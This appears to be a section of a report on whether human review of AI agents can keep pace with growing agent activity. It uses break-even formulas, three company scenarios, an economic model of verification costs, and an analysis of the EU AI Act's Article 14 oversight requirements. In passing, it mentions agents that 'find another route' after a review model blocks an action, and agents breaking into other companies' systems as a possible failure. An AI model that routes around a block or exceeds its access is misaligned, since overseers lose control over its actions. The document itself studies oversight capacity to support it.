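Token counts are also an imperfect measure of activity. Most published counts probably include the text that models read as well as the text they write, and an agent may reread its whole record before each action. If every action adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten actions and about 5 million over a hundred, so ten times as many actions require reading about 92 times as many tokens. Token counts already reflect longer runs, so a forecaster who multiplies token growth by growth in run length counts the same increase twice.

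Past forecasts of token use have been far too low. According to I/O Fund, the consultancy Tirias Research predicted in 2023 that annual output would reach 20 trillion tokens by the end of 2024, and later estimated that it had reached 667 trillion. In mid-2025 Tirias raised its forecast for 2030 to 76.9 quadrillion tokens a year, but actual use is already about 75% above that.

Gartner (2026), another consultancy, predicts that an average Global Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is more than 10,000-fold growth in three years, or more than 21-fold a year. Gartner gives no method in its announcement and doesn't say how many hours each agent would run, so the prediction is best treated as a guess.

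People already can't read everything AI writes for them. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and estimates that this included about 1 million tokens of output per employee per day. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take each employee 50 hours a day.

### The break-even rule

Suppose activity grows by a factor *G* each year and reviewer-hours grow by a factor *h*. The time available per agent-hour then changes by a factor of *h*/*G*. To stay within that time, a company has to reduce its feedback per unit of activity each year by

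$$1 - \frac{h}{G}$$

With tenfold growth in activity and twice the reviewer-hours, that is 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

| Growth in activity per year | Required fall if reviewer-hours stay constant | If they grow by 20% | If they double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| 30-fold | 97% | 96% | 93% |

These reductions compound. If people now spend six minutes on feedback for every hour an agent works, and that time falls by 80% each year, they will spend about three seconds per hour after three years.

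For checking, it is optimistic to assume that reviewer-hours will double every year. Companies can buy more training feedback quickly, as Mercor's growth shows, but their own staff do most of the checking. An employee who spends two hours a week on reviews can double that four times, to 32 hours, but a fifth doubling would require 64 hours a week.

A company that uses only a small share *r* of its reviewer-hours has some time before it must reduce anything. If its feedback per agent-hour stays the same, its reviewers become fully occupied after

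$$\frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln(G/h)} \text{ years}$$

With *G* = 10 and *h* = 2, a company that now uses 5% of its reviewer-hours would run out of them in about 22 months. Halving the length of every check would add only five months, because the workload per reviewer grows fivefold each year.

### Three scenarios

A hypothetical company has 1,000 agents that each run for 2,000 hours a year, and 100 full-time reviewers who supply 200,000 hours in total. In the first scenario, the agents work independently and programs check most of their results. In the second, they work in company teams of ten. In the third, each group of ten agents represents ten different principals.

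In the table, (A) marks an assumption and (E) an estimate based on evidence from earlier sections. The unmarked numbers follow from the others.

| | Independent agents, checkable tasks | One owner's interacting teams | Agents of many principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 2 million (A) | 2 million (A) | 2 million (A) |
| Distinct situations | 100 (A) | 100 (A) | 100 (A) |
| Judgements per situation | 10 (A) | 90 (A) | 900 (A) |
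| Time per teaching judgement | 5 minutes (A) | 27 minutes (E) | 27 minutes (E) |
| **Teaching hours** | 83 | 4,050 | 40,500 |
| Checks per agent-hour | 0.01 (A) | 0.05 (A) | 0.05 (A) |
| Time per check | 5 minutes (A) | 27 minutes (E) | 54 minutes (A) |
| **Checking hours** | 1,667 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of reviewer-hours used | 0.9% | 25% | 65% |

The 90 judgements cover every departure by a single agent when ten agents have ten options each. This count assumes that the developers already know which arrangement is stable and that annotators make no mistakes. With ten principals, each comparison needs ten labels, for a total of 900 labels. The 54 minutes allow for two reviewers per check, one from each side of a dispute.

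The next table assumes that activity grows tenfold a year (E), reviewer-hours double (A), and everything else stays the same (A). The company repeats its teaching every year because comparisons become outdated. The last three columns show the share of reviewer-hours that each scenario needs.

| Year | Agent-hours | Reviewer-hours | Independent agents | Interacting teams | Many principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
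| 1 | 2 million | 200,000 | 0.9% | 25% | 65% |
| 2 | 20 million | 400,000 | 4% | 114% | 235% |
| 3 | 200 million | 800,000 | 21% | 563% | 1,130% |
| 4 | 2 billion | 1.6 million | 104% | 2,813% | 5,628% |

The company with interacting teams runs out of reviewer time in the second year. To stay within the hours its reviewers have (45,000 in the first year, 90,000 in the second and so on), it would have to reduce its checks from one per 20 agent-hours to one per 2,500 by the fourth year. By then, even checking the independent agents takes slightly more time than the reviewers have, although people check only one of every hundred agent-hours.

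The third scenario is worse than it looks from the percentages. A seller's staff can't judge on the buyer's behalf, so spare hours on one side don't clear a backlog on the other.

### Which assumption matters most?

The interacting teams need 4.5 million hours of feedback in the third year but have 800,000. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The ranges are a matter of judgement.

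| Assumption | Low value | Hours needed | High value | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checks per agent-hour | 0.001 | 94,000 | 1 | 90 million |
| growth in activity per year | 4-fold | 724,000 | 30-fold | 40.5 million |
| time per check | 5 minutes | 837,000 | 4 hours | 40 million |
| distinct situations | 10 | 4.5 million | 10,000 | 4.9 million |

The number of checks per agent-hour matters by far the most, changing the result almost a thousandfold. One check an hour is not extreme, since an agent that needs approval for every action would request it far more often. The company also controls this assumption most directly, so the forecast depends heavily on how much checking the company considers necessary.

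The growth rate comes second because it compounds. If activity grows fourfold a year, close to the recent rate for Google's API, the teams' reviewers still have enough time in the third year.

Teaching hardly affects the total, but only because people never need to judge more than one agent's deviation at a time. If they had to judge every joint choice of ten agents with ten options each, one situation would take 10 billion judgements and 4.5 billion hours, while the whole data industry can buy perhaps 47 to 117 million hours a year. For groups whose agents can interact in any way, teaching could therefore become impossible before checking does.

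### Two cost curves

Economists have a more general version of this argument. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource in an economy full of agents will be people's capacity to verify what the agents have done. They rank all tasks by difficulty, from *i* = 0 to *i* = 1, and give each task two costs:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \cdot \ell(i)}{E}$$

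The cost of having an agent do the task, *c*<sub>A</sub>, falls as *K* rises, where *K* combines computing power and the knowledge available to models. The cost of having a person verify the result, *c*<sub>H</sub>, depends on the wage *w*, the time ℓ a mistake takes to show up, and the reviewer's experience *E*. A compiler reports some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

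Companies automate a task if an agent is cheaper than the wage. They can afford to verify it if the cost is below a budget *B*, the most they would pay for safety. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | safe industrial zone | runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | human artisan zone | pure tacit zone |

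Suppose agents can cheaply do half of all tasks, people can afford to verify 60%, and verifiable tasks are spread evenly over the range of difficulty. Then 30% of tasks are in the safe zone and 20% are in the risk zone. If *K* doubles, agents can do every task, and the risk zone grows to 40%. Companies have a reason to use agents in the risk zone because they keep the profits while others bear much of the harm.

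Verification can also become more expensive. People learn to check work partly by doing routine work themselves, so if agents take over the routine work, fewer people will learn to check it. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and others of a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline is consistent with their concern, but it doesn't measure people's ability to verify agents' work.

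Experienced reviewers work faster, but their wages may rise more than their speed does. If wages grow with experience to the power 1.5, a reviewer with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time and earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much. Reviews also produce records that developers can use to train agents to do more tasks, which can add to the activity that people must check.

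The model describes alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend, as something that decays without maintenance. If people devote a share *T* of their time to steering and verification, alignment settles at

$$\tau^* = \frac{T}{T + \eta\,\Delta}$$

where Δ is the share of tasks that agents can cheaply do minus the share that people can afford to verify, and η measures how readily agents drift. When Δ is 0.4 and η is 1, raising *T* from 10% to 50% lifts alignment from 0.2 to 0.56. If Δ is negative, the model sets it to zero and predicts no drift at all.

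That last step is a weakness. Before *K* doubled in the example, Δ was 50% − 60% = −10%, so the model predicts no drift, even though 20% of tasks were already cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from this overlap and that Δ is only a simplified measure of it. The size of the risk zone is therefore a safer number for a company to track than Δ.

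The larger problem is that none of these curves is fitted to data. The plots are illustrations, and the model takes wages, safety budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The gap also widens largely because the model has *K* lower the cost of automation but leaves it out of the cost of verification. If more computing power also produced better tests and clearer records of what agents did, both costs would fall, and the gap could shrink.

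Catalini and colleagues name three forces that could prevent the gap from doing serious harm: tools that summarise agents' behaviour so that an expert can judge it, simulated practice that builds experience faster, and agents designed to become more cautious when oversight weakens. They are sceptical of using AI to verify AI, because errors the AIs share can make more work look verified than really is. Their model shows which quantities should be measured, but it can't predict when reviewers will run out.

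Their cost of verification includes the whole period in which a mistake could remain hidden, whereas the forecasting model's *u* counts only the reviewer's working time. A 27-minute check of an agent's investment decision may reveal little, because nobody can know the result for years.

### Can the need for feedback fall fast enough?

The strongest reason for optimism is that companies have already reduced human checks by the required amount. Cursor's review model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. If people had previously approved every action and now handled only the blocked ones, human checks would fall by about 96%, the equivalent of two consecutive years of 80% reductions. In practice, people handle even fewer, because agents often find another route after a block.

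A switch like that happens only once, though. To offset another two years of tenfold growth, people would have to handle 0.16% of the actions, and about 0.006% after two more years. Each reduction also leaves more failures that only the reviewing model could catch.

Activity may also grow mostly in work that needs little human checking. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products were in areas where people can verify the output in seconds. Agents also did a large amount of work with almost no human checking when they put the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Suppose half of a company's agent-hours are spent on easily checked tasks and half in interacting teams. If the first half grows 18-fold and the second doubles, total activity grows tenfold, but the teams need only twice as much human checking. Applying the total growth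 rate to every kind of work would greatly exaggerate the shortage of human feedback.

A third argument is that ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 13,500 hours of audits however many runs there are. The company with interacting teams could supply those hours in every year of the forecast, even if correlated failures meant the audits took several times as many hours in the first year.

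This is enough to keep the failure rate constant, but not the number of failures. If each run lasts an hour, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 200 failures in the first year and 20,000 in the third. To keep the third year's failures at 200, the company would have to show that fewer than one run in a million fails. That takes about 3 million audits and 1.35 million hours, and the company would have only 800,000 hours. A constant failure rate may be acceptable when agents name files badly, but hardly when they break into other companies' systems.

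The main difficulty with the optimistic case is that people may check less either because agents need less checking or because reviewers have run out of time. A count of approvals looks the same either way. A company can distinguish the two causes by planting failures and measuring what share its reviewers and programs catch. If that share holds steady while checks per agent-hour fall by 80%, the need for feedback has fallen.

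The optimistic case is probably right for independent agents on checkable tasks over the next few years. There is much less evidence that it holds for interacting groups, because almost all the measured savings come from coding agents that each work for one user.

### What the law requires

Laws could require companies to keep a minimum level of human checks. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its general rule on human oversight, Article 14, doesn't apply yet and doesn't set a number of reviewers, hours or checks.

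The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

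A company could therefore assign one person to ten agents or to a thousand, as long as the oversight is still effective. It would be hard to argue that three seconds of attention per agent-hour is effective, but the article gives no figure that rules it out.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. Otherwise, checks have to grow as fast as the matches that people act on, so a company can't use the break-even rule to reduce the share that people check. If two people each spend five minutes on a match, a million matches would take about 167,000 hours.

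The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. It didn't change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the European Commission to limit that article's requirement for some products if other EU law protects people equally well. A system already on the market when the rules take effect generally doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly.

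Many agents will remain outside the article even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. An agent that screens job applicants is likely to qualify. One that runs an office vending machine, as Anthropic's did, probably wouldn't, although Anthropic's system later lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console in a trial at the Wall Street Journal. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems that people intend to leave mostly alone.

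How much human time Article 14 eventually requires will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, while an experiment could show whether a reviewer responsible for a hundred agents presses it in time. Testing by experiment would give companies a reason to keep more reviewers.

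The article also requires that reviewers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems neglects the context in which people use them. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias, but the company that employs them decides how many agents each reviewer must watch.
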